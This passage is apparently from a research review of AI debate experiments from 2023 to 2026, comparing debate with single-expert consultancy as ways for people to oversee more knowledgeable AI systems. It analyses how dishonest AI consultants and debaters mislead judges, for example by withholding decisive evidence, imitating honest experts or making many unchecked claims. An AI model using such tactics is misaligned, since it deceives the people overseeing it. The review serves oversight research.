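The timing is harder to correct for. The group collected debates from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and some participants came or went between spring and summer. By the time the regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. Their general experience as judges should have helped them in consultancy, but their unfamiliarity with the protocol should have hurt, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Comparing only sessions from June onwards would help, though the sample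 would be even smaller. A cleaner experiment would run both protocols during the same weeks and assign each question to one of them at random.

Six of the paper's seven authors also took part as debaters and judges. They knew whether they were judging a debate or a consultancy and what the group hoped to find, though not who else was in a session or which side was honest. An author who expected debate to work might, without meaning to, have read debates a little more carefully, or put a different amount of effort into lying as a debater than as a consultant.

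The two judges with perfect records over 36 human debates were both authors, according to one of them, who posts on LessWrong as phone.spinning. Without these two, who knew the experiment unusually well, judges would have been right in 94 of 118 human debates, or about 80%, nearly 5 points below the 84% for all judges. Comparing this directly with the 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because that figure may include sessions the same two people judged, and the other author says they did worse in the other conditions.

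### The dispute on LessWrong

habryka (2023) posted a link to the paper under the title *Debate helps supervise human experts*, and the discussion on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers comment on new work, soon turned to whether the result was positive at all. One commenter doubted that 84% against 74% deserved to be called promising. The commenter noted that the experiment had four conditions, that the researchers reported a significant difference in accuracy for only one pair of them, and that even this had *p* = 0.04. The commenter called it a "de-facto negative result" and suspected that academic incentives would have led the group to present any result as good news. The same commenter was glad that somebody had run the study and accepted some of its other findings, such as the smaller number of rounds in human debates. Although no optimist about debate, the commenter had expected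 a larger effect.

The suspicion about incentives doesn't fit this group very well. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some of the same researchers had already published two papers and stated in the titles that debate did not help.

The statistical objection is more serious. Four conditions make six pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8%. The difference between human debate and human consultancy would clearly not be significant at that threshold.

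Michael replied that the group had made no such correction, and that this comparison was its primary endpoint, the result by which it had planned to judge the experiment. If so, it needs no correction, because the correction is meant for researchers who test several differences and then pick the best one. The claim is plausible, since consultancy was meant to provide a comparison for debate. But the group collected as much data as it could instead of aiming for a fixed number. It also already had four months of debates when it developed the consultancy baseline, and a plan made partway through is a weaker safeguard than one made before the first session.

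Michael also gave reasons why an experiment like this might miss a real benefit. Each human debate takes about two hours of people's time, plus the work of training and motivating them, which makes it hard to run enough debates. The group had 154 sessions of one kind and 96 of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, it would have needed roughly 260 of each, or about a thousand hours in total at that rate.

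He also argued that the benefit of debate should grow with the expertise gap, which was small here because a story takes only about half an hour to read. The group couldn't easily widen the gap, because judges who have seen one debate about a story know too much to judge another, so they need a new story for each question. He described consultancy as a fairly strong baseline and said the result was best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. The evidence on efficiency is stronger when measured in rounds (*p* < 0.0001), although debates were only slightly shorter in total text.

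These would be good reasons not to give up on debate after a null result, but they don't strengthen a weak positive one. This experiment also didn't test the prediction that a larger gap would produce a larger benefit. Still, the best estimate is a 10-point gain, so it would be wrong to call the result "negative". In the two-turn experiment of 2022, the best estimate was a small loss. The 2023 data favour debate, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

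A rerun of the judging gives the result a little further support. Valentine, who worked on the 2024 study *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reports that his team gave the human transcripts from 2023 to GPT-4 to judge. Like the human judges, GPT-4 was more accurate on debates than on consultancies, and it agreed with them much more often on debates. His team left these results out of its paper, and he gives no figures. The rerun suggests that the difference doesn't depend entirely on the quirks of the 19 people who judged. But it can't correct for an uneven choice of debaters, consultants or stories, and the human judges had shaped every transcript with their questions. GPT-4 had also probably seen the stories in training, since they are in the public domain.

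### Why a dishonest consultant can't just keep quiet

habryka raised a different puzzle. Dishonest human consultants persuaded judges only 40% of the time. But the consultant is the only one who has read the story, and could simply refuse to answer any questions. The judge would then have to guess, and the consultant would win half the time. How could skilled debaters do worse than someone who says nothing?

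Michael answered that the judge knows which option the consultant is defending, but not whether the consultant is honest. An honest consultant also wants to win, so they have every reason to produce evidence. A consultant who refuses to answer is therefore probably lying, and the judge can choose the other option. Refusing would help a dishonest consultant only if honest consultants refused just as often. habryka accepted the explanation, though he still found 40% surprisingly low.

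A short calculation shows where the 50% belongs. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom judges believe, and *d* the share of dishonest ones. With equal numbers of each, judge accuracy is

½*h* + ½(1 − *d*) = ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2

If judges can't tell honest consultants from dishonest ones, *h* equals *d* and accuracy is 50%, whatever the value of *d*. For example, a judge who distrusts every consultant is right half the time, but no liar wins. So a liar whom judges can't detect won't necessarily win half of the sessions, because the outcome depends on how trusting the judge is.

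In the experiment, *d* was 40%, so *h* must have been about 88% to give the observed 74%. Judges were fairly trusting, but they also often noticed deception. To fool them more often, a dishonest consultant has to act like an honest one while leaving out any evidence that would settle the question.

### Where the wrong verdicts came from

The case for debate in the paper doesn't rest only on the accuracy figures. Michael and colleagues also went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the reasons. A session could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. These were the most common reasons, along with a few that help to compare the protocols:

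| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates (24 errors) | Consultancies (25 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest expert didn't present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played on a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest expert didn't respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
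| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

Eight of the wrong verdicts in debates, a third of the total, came from judges who stopped either after the opening statements or right after changing their minds. In the first case, the judge had heard no rebuttals, much like judges in the single-turn experiment of 2022. In the second, neither debater had had a chance to answer the argument that persuaded the judge. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations, or rewarding correct verdicts more. If an extra round had corrected all eight verdicts and spoiled no others, accuracy would have been about 90%. phone.spinning likewise guessed that more careful judges could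 reach at least 90%, close to the limit set by faulty questions.

In consultancy, the most common problem was evidence that the judge never saw. An honest debater can quote a damaging line unprompted, while a judge facing a dishonest consultant has to guess that the line exists and then get the consultant to quote it. Both authors who commented on LessWrong thought these errors would be harder to fix through training. That seems right, particularly for sources much longer than a short story, where asking for the text around a few quotations would reveal only a tiny part of the source. But judges had only just started learning to question consultants, so consultancy probably had some room to improve too.

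The labels are less informative about causes than they seem, because the researchers assigned them after learning the correct answer, and only to debates that had gone wrong. Honest debaters may also have missed important evidence in many of the 130 debates that judges decided correctly. Without knowing how often that happened, one can't tell how much missed evidence contributed to the 24 errors. The counts are also small, with eleven debates behind the 46% and six behind the 25%.

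### Would more skilled debaters help?

Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This trend matters more for the future of debate than the 10-point gap in accuracy between the two methods. Two things in the paper support the inference.

Judges were about 6 percentage points more accurate when the debaters were students rather than GPT-4, and about 6 points less accurate when the consultants were students rather than GPT-4. Rough tests on the published percentages give *p* ≈ 0.22 for the debaters, *p* ≈ 0.33 for the consultants, and *p* ≈ 0.13 for the overall trend of the two differences going in opposite directions. These figures would be weak evidence even if GPT-4 and the students had differed only in skill.

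The result for AI consultancy also depended heavily on who was judging, and a different group of judges might easily have produced a different trend. In the mixed-effects model, judges' skill varied far more with AI consultants than in any other condition. By the model's estimates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97% of the time with an AI consultant, while a judge one standard deviation below average would do barely better than guessing.

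The other support is the error analysis. Poor use of evidence by the honest side was involved in 46% of debate errors, and withheld evidence was involved in 52% of consultancy errors. The researchers argue that the first kind of error should become rarer as debaters improve, and that the second should become more common. They add that dishonest debaters would improve as well, so the question needs further testing.

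This qualification removes most of the argument's force when it is applied to debate. If better honest debaters had won all eleven debates in which they had missed important evidence, accuracy would have risen to 141 out of 154, or about 92%. But equally improved dishonest debaters could have cancelled that gain by winning just eleven of the 130 debates that the honest side won, about one in twelve. Nobody knows how many of those 130 a better dishonest debater could have won. The researchers examined only the debates that the honest side lost, so they were bound to find the honest side's mistakes. A review of the debates that the dishonest side lost would presumably find plenty of missed opportunities for lying.

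The researchers acknowledge this difficulty when discussing their study's limits. To spot a dishonest debater's mistake, someone has to think of a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have exposed it. They think that finding such lies, if they exist, may require AI debaters under strong pressure to win.

The argument about consultancy is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting errors. More skilled consultants are better at defending both true and false answers, and they have no opponent to object. Judges already believed honest consultants about 88% of the time but dishonest ones only 40% of the time, so greater skill could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it. If judges couldn't tell dishonest consultants from honest ones, accuracy would fall to 50%.

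In debate, the opponent improves at the same rate, so whether the judge benefits depends on whether extra skill helps more in exposing lies than in telling them. The case for debate assumes that it does, so the error analysis can't establish this. Testing it requires debaters who differ in skill and little else, which later experiments tried to arrange with language models.

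## People judging debates between language models, 2024

Human debaters differ in many ways besides skill, but with language models, researchers can make the debaters more persuasive while keeping the rules and judges the same. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues did this for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People judged some of the debates, and AI models judged many more. The team ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. Its strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that November. All of the debaters were 2023 models, which are now several generations old.

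### The debates

As in the New York experiment of 2023, the questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY and concerned science fiction stories that the judges never saw. A question qualified if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and if readers agreed that it needed some context from the story. The team then checked each question by hand and removed those that didn't work with two options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. No judge could see two questions about the same story, which left 200 questions for all the work with people, including 47 used in the main test.

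Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so no transcript exceeded 900 words of argument. Before each speech, the model planned in a private scratchpad, where it was instructed to give the judge context in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Without these instructions, the models tended to repeat themselves.

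The debaters marked their quotations, and software compared each one with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Judges saw exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow.

The team tested four conditions:

- In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript.
- In interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions after each of the first two rounds, and both debaters saw what the judge wrote.
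- In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo put questions to the consultant, and a person read the finished transcript.
- In interactive consultancy, the person asked the questions.

Judges could not stop early or ask for more rounds, as they could in 2023.

### The judges

The team recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week practising on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers afterwards. In a second week they judged 24 hard questions without feedback, and the team kept 21 of them.

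Khan and colleagues chose those 21 judges by how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not use accuracy because people supervising a system that knows more than they do would not have an answer key. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order.

In the main test, the team assigned all 47 questions to every judge and rotated which questions appeared in which condition. Debate and consultancy ran during the same weeks, with paid outsiders as judges. This fixed two weaknesses of the 2023 experiment, which had started consultancy late and used researchers as judges.

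The judges gave 953 verdicts, or about 240 per condition. The software generated a new transcript each time, so two people judging the same question in the same condition read different arguments.

### Accuracy in each condition

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and its two options were right 60% of the time.

The paper shows confidence intervals only as bars in a chart, so those in this report's table are rough calculations that treat every verdict as independent. The separate figures for the two kinds of consultancy are also reconstructed from the published *p*-values, assuming these came from simple comparisons of two proportions.

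| Condition | Verdicts | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 480 | 60% | 56–64% |
| Static consultancy | about 240 | about 76% (reconstructed) | 71–81% |
| Interactive consultancy | about 240 | about 81% (reconstructed) | 76–86% |
| Static debate | about 240 | 88% | 84–92% |
| Interactive debate | about 240 | 88% | 84–92% |
| Judges with the text | not tested | 89% (from Pang and colleagues) | none |

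Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (*p* = 0.001) and the interactive one (*p* = 0.048). The overall gap of 10 points is the same as in 2023, but the evidence for it is much better. With nearly 500 verdicts on each protocol, the gap is about four standard errors instead of two. The verdicts weren't independent, because several people judged each question. But both protocols used the same questions, and a question that was easy in one was probably easy in the other. Debate also did better in every preliminary experiment that included both protocols.

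### Asking questions did not help

Khan and colleagues report identical judge accuracy in static debates and in interactive ones, where the judge can ask questions. This surprised them because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. No earlier experiment had compared the two formats directly, and the case for letting judges ask questions had been based on the 2023 pilots.

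With about 240 verdicts on each side of the comparison, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this kind of interaction, but not a modest one. The interaction was also limited, since a judge could intervene only twice and the debate ended after the third round whether or not the judge was satisfied. In a survey that 16 of the judges answered during the preliminary experiments, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

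The researchers reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. They blamed an unanswered question or concern in only 5% of them, so debaters who ignored the judge don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Far more often, the honest debater had quoted the wrong lines, and a question from the judge can't fix that if the model doesn't find the right lines when asked.

The reconstructed figures for consultancy suggest that people may have questioned the expert slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo did. But a 5-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions of either protocol.

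### What the low baseline does to the gain

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the unaided baseline, but this gain is hard to compare with the null results of 2022 because the baselines differ. Unaided judges in the single-turn experiment could skim the story for 90 seconds and got between 62% and 70% right, while here they had no story at all. Their accuracy was close to guessing, so almost any honest information would improve it. Consultancy alone raised accuracy by 18 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10.

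The 60% is uncertain because it comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, with about 20 verdicts on each. People without the story probably share hunches about which option sounds right, so 20 verdicts on one question add little information beyond the first few. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval around the 60% would run from 50% to 70%, and judges might have done no better than chance.

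The 89% accuracy for people who have read the story is uncertain too, because the team took it from QuALITY's own validation and didn't test such readers itself. The team expected its judges to do better than that with the text, because it had kept only questions that every reader without a time limit got right. The judges' 88% accuracy with debate therefore doesn't mean that a debate is as good as reading the story.

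A more awkward gap is that no human judges saw the quotations without the arguments. The team did test this with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily in its own words. In the 2022 experiments, too, people who could consult the story did at least as well with the snippets alone as with the arguments added. Among the surveyed judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. It's quite possible that people would have scored 88% or more from the competing quotations alone. If so, the debate helped by bringing out evidence, and the arguments were at best harmless.

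Khan and colleagues limit their claims to debates where the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also tried debates between models with no text hidden from the judge, and these did not help AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, also without a hidden passage.

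### Making the debaters more persuasive

The team used two methods to strengthen a debater, neither of which retrained the model. The main one is best-of-*N* sampling. With *N* = 16, which the debaters and consultants in the main human test used, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 drafts of its next speech.
2. The software checks the quotations in each draft.
3. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each draft beside a placeholder speech in which the opponent merely insists on being right. It gives the probability that it would choose the draft's side.
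4. The draft with the highest probability goes into the debate.

In the other method, critique and refinement, a model that has the story writes several criticisms of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to revise the draft. This produced less persuasive debaters than choosing among drafts did.

Both methods reward whatever convinces a reader who hasn't seen the story, so they should make both lies and true arguments more convincing. For debate, it matters which improves more.

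To rate persuasiveness, the team held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four underlying models with different amounts of this optimisation. Each met four opponents on 291 questions and argued both sides of every question. From the results the team calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

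On this scale, a debater with a 62-point lead wins 59% of the time, and one with a 201-point lead wins 76% of the time. The rating can be calculated without an answer key because it depends only on which debater the judge believed.

The team then used the answer key to give each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. With AI judges, debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other on a new set of questions, the AI judge was more accurate if the debating model had a higher rating. In consultancy, the AI judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

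Michael and colleagues had inferred this pattern from comparing GPT-4 with students, and evidence from a range of debaters now supports it. However, models trained to be helpful and honest often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge look accurate. In the 2024 experiments, the team repeatedly rewrote its prompts to prevent this. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models more prone to deception.

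### Did people become more accurate too?

People judged debates more accurately when the debaters were better models. In a further experiment, people gave 519 verdicts on debates between copies of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and between copies of GPT-3.5 (rated −60). The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test was rated 141. People were less accurate with either of the weaker models than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models.

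The two weaker models gave very similar results, although the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and AI judges probably find different things persuasive. Better models also have other advantages, such as GPT-4-Turbo inventing fewer quotations than the other two in the AI-judged debates, and that alone could make its debates easier to judge.

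A cleaner test would have people judge debates by one model with and without the selection of drafts. The preliminary experiments come close to this. Accuracy in static debates with GPT-4 models ranged from 86% to 92%. The first of these experiments used no optimisation, and accuracy in the main test, which had the most heavily optimised debaters, was 88%. These results give no sign that picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts made people more accurate, though the experiments used different questions and slightly different rules, which could hide a small effect. Still, the claim in the paper's title, that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers, has solid support only for AI judges. The evidence for human judges is a comparison between stronger and weaker models.

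The first experiment used GPT-4-32k, a version of the model whose debates had given judges only 78% accuracy in the New York experiment. Better instructions may explain part of the improvement, though the New York figure came from just 87 debates.

### Confidence and voting

Judges stated their confidence in steps of 5 percentage points, from 5% to 95%, and could not answer 50%. They had all practised with an online calibration game, because an earlier scoring system had led many of them to believe that stating the highest possible confidence was always the best strategy.

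The team measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores 0.04, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64, so lower is better. Judges scored lower in debate than in consultancy, and in debates they were also underconfident. In static debate, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. This implies that they were right about 77% of the time on the remaining questions.

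In 2023, by contrast, judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the rules, because judges in 2024 could not report more than 95% confidence.

Pooling several verdicts on the same question helped even more. When the researchers added up the confidence that up to six judges gave to each answer, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so pooling may have cancelled out careless judging, weak speeches by the honest debater, or both. Pooling also takes several times as much labour per question.

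### Why judges got it wrong

Judges gave 161 wrong verdicts. For each one, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled one or more causes of the error.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | not applicable |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | not applicable |
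| Honest expert chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent adequately | not applicable | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| Correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |

The two main causes of the honest side's losses were the same as in 2023, but each accounted for a larger share. GPT-4-Turbo often overlooked a line that would have settled the question, or repeated one it had already used. The researchers conclude that weak debaters limited accuracy more than weak judges did. However, as in 2023, they looked only at debates that the honest side lost.

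About a quarter of the errors in debate involved answers that no short quotation could establish. Barnes had described the same problem in her team's debates about stories. Stronger debaters would not necessarily solve it.

### AI persuasion since then

Language models have become much more persuasive since 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with one persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI models, which included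 Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o, moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense of having been lied to.

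In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

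None of these conversations had an opponent, so they resemble consultancy much more than debate. They add to the evidence that a single persuasive expert is dangerous, because listeners did not notice false claims on their own. The comparison to consultancy is loose, however, because consultancy judges know that the expert may be lying, and they are trying to find the right answer. These participants had no such warning and were giving opinions on policies, which have no agreed right answer.

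The finding has mixed implications for debate. If both debaters are AI models, both can produce many claims, so neither gains an edge from volume alone. Word limits also remove much of the advantage of volume. A debater in the 2024 experiment could write at most 450 words in total, compared with very roughly 1,900 for the unrestricted AI in an average conversation and 350 for the restricted one. But an honest debater under the same limit has to use some of those words to rebut false claims, and refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a judge who can't spot false claims alone can do so once an opponent points them out. The 2024 experiment suggests that people can, at least when the opponent has a story to quote from.

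*This House Debates AI* provides some evidence on persuasion with an opponent present. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model had a win rate of 51.2% based on the raters' verdicts. Raters generally gave it higher marks than its opponents for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and for how convincing it was. The model was older than most of those in the 2026 experiments, so the even score doesn't show that an opponent cancels the AI's advantage. The raters were also choosing the better debater, so their verdicts don't show whether they would have recognised the truth.

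## Judges who already hold a view: experiments of 2025 and 2026

The earlier experiments used science fiction stories that judges hadn't read, so the judges had no prior opinions about the plots. This was convenient, but it left out the belief bias that Irving and colleagues had warned about. People who supervise real AI systems will have opinions about many of the questions they judge. Some of those opinions will be wrong, and people with similar backgrounds will often be wrong about the same things.

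Two later studies used questions about the real world and asked each judge for an answer before and after hearing from the AI. The first answer serves as the judge's unaided baseline. Comparing the two answers shows how many judges gave up a wrong answer and how many gave up a right one.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about their views on COVID-19 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They picked 68 of the respondents as judges, half with views in line with mainstream science and half sceptical of it.

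The judges assessed 121 claims from CheckCOVID, a dataset of true and false statements that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in wearing masks could still misjudge this claim.

Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the judge could question either of them in each round. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. Debaters and consultants both had reference sources to cite. After the third round, the judge answered again. A session took about 11 minutes, and the results cover 448 sessions of each kind.

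The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at the NeurIPS conference, adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Across the two topics, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The earlier abstract covers COVID-19 alone and gives a single advantage of 10 points, so the climate advantage was presumably about 4. The COVID-19 results break down as follows:

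| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

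Both abstracts describe an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy (71.1 − 55.9 and 69.0 − 64.3). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

The overall 10-point difference is fairly reliable. The 95% interval would run from about 4 to 16 points if every session were independent, but the true interval is wider because the same people judged many sessions. The averages per participant imply that only about 51 of the 68 participants judged any debates, while all 68 judged consultancies. But the two sets of sessions started from similar accuracy, so the imbalance probably didn't matter much.

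The results for each belief group are less certain. The 4.7-point difference for sceptical judges was not significant (*p* = 0.2). A rough test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between the two groups gives *p* ≈ 0.10, so it is too early to conclude that debate helps judges with mainstream views more.

### A single adviser changed right answers to wrong ones

Rahman and colleagues also report how judges responded to consultants who agreed or disagreed with their first answer. Regrouping those counts by whether the consultant was honest shows that the losses came mostly from judges believing dishonest consultants. Judges ended up believing honest consultants in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) and dishonest ones in 144 of 230 (63%). Mainstream judges believed dishonest consultants 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptical judges. People who distrust official science may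 also be warier of an AI system that cites it, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

In the 2023 experiment, human consultants convinced judges of a wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4o was much better at misleading judges about COVID-19, where there was no hidden story and judges could not ask for the lines it had left out.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges switched answers in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which a consultant argued against their first answer. In 71 of those 133 sessions, the judge's first answer had been right. These counts seem to conflict with the paper's statement that disagreement with a judge's initial belief frequently triggered resistance.

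Having an opponent mostly prevented this kind of damage. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions under both protocols, so debate's entire advantage for these judges came from their abandoning fewer correct answers.

The closest evidence on whether debate can correct a firm mistake comes from judges whose first answer was wrong and who were at least 70% confident in it. They changed to the right answer in 33.3% of debates and 41.9% of consultancies. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29), but there is no evidence here that debate corrects confident errors better than consultancy does.

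The claims were also a weak test of belief bias. Sceptical judges started out only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream ones, so a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 had little bearing on whether they got these claims right. If the researchers had used only claims on which the two groups disagree, they would have learned more about what debate does when the truth contradicts a judge's beliefs.

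Judges were overconfident under both protocols, particularly when they claimed more than 80% confidence. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did in consultancy.

The team also tested AI judges. Those given a persona imitating a participant's background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced systems. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19, so the AI judges' scores may partly reflect that training.

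### Little-known scientific developments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a study on topics that most people understand only vaguely. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, planets outside the solar system and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things).

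Each topic has a true and a false general statement. For supersonic flight, the true one is that humans have built aircraft that can travel at or above the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has managed to do so reliably. Each question offers two more specific statements, one true and one false. In one question about supersonic flight, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable. Someone who believes the false general statement should be drawn to the false specific one. Before the debates, people's general and specific beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

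A participant went through these steps:

1. They chose between the two general statements.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate of three rounds or questioned a consultant for three rounds.
4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence.

Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultants, with at most 100 words per speech. Each person took part in only one session, so nothing they learned from one debate could influence another. The debates were static. Both debaters wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, because the same group had found a bias towards the second speaker when debaters took turns (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*).

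In the first round of the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater, who hasn't yet seen that speech, argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told each debater to argue from the general statement that matched its side and never to assume the opposing one. Otherwise, the two might have ended up arguing for the same position in different words. But the rule forced the dishonest debater to deny that supersonic aircraft work, a claim that anyone who remembers Concorde can reject. A dishonest debater free to choose a subtler argument might have won more often.

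Neither side had verified quotations to cite, so judges had to rely on plausibility and what they already knew. Experts in these fields did not check the statements either. The researchers count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is correct depends on what one calls an organ.

### The gain from debate and the comparison with consultancy

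Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the belief groups. This left 507 people, whom they divided among five experiments. The group sizes below add up to 493, which leaves 14 people unaccounted for.

| Experiment | People | Correct before | Correct after | Corrected *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
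| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The *p*-values include a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. With ten tests, it multiplies the smallest *p*-value by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. Researchers report any product above 1 as 1.0. The uncorrected value behind a corrected *p* of 1.0 may therefore have been as low as 0.1 or 0.2, so a corrected *p* of 1.0 doesn't mean that the data show no effect.

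The main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In that experiment, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The result remains significant after correction.

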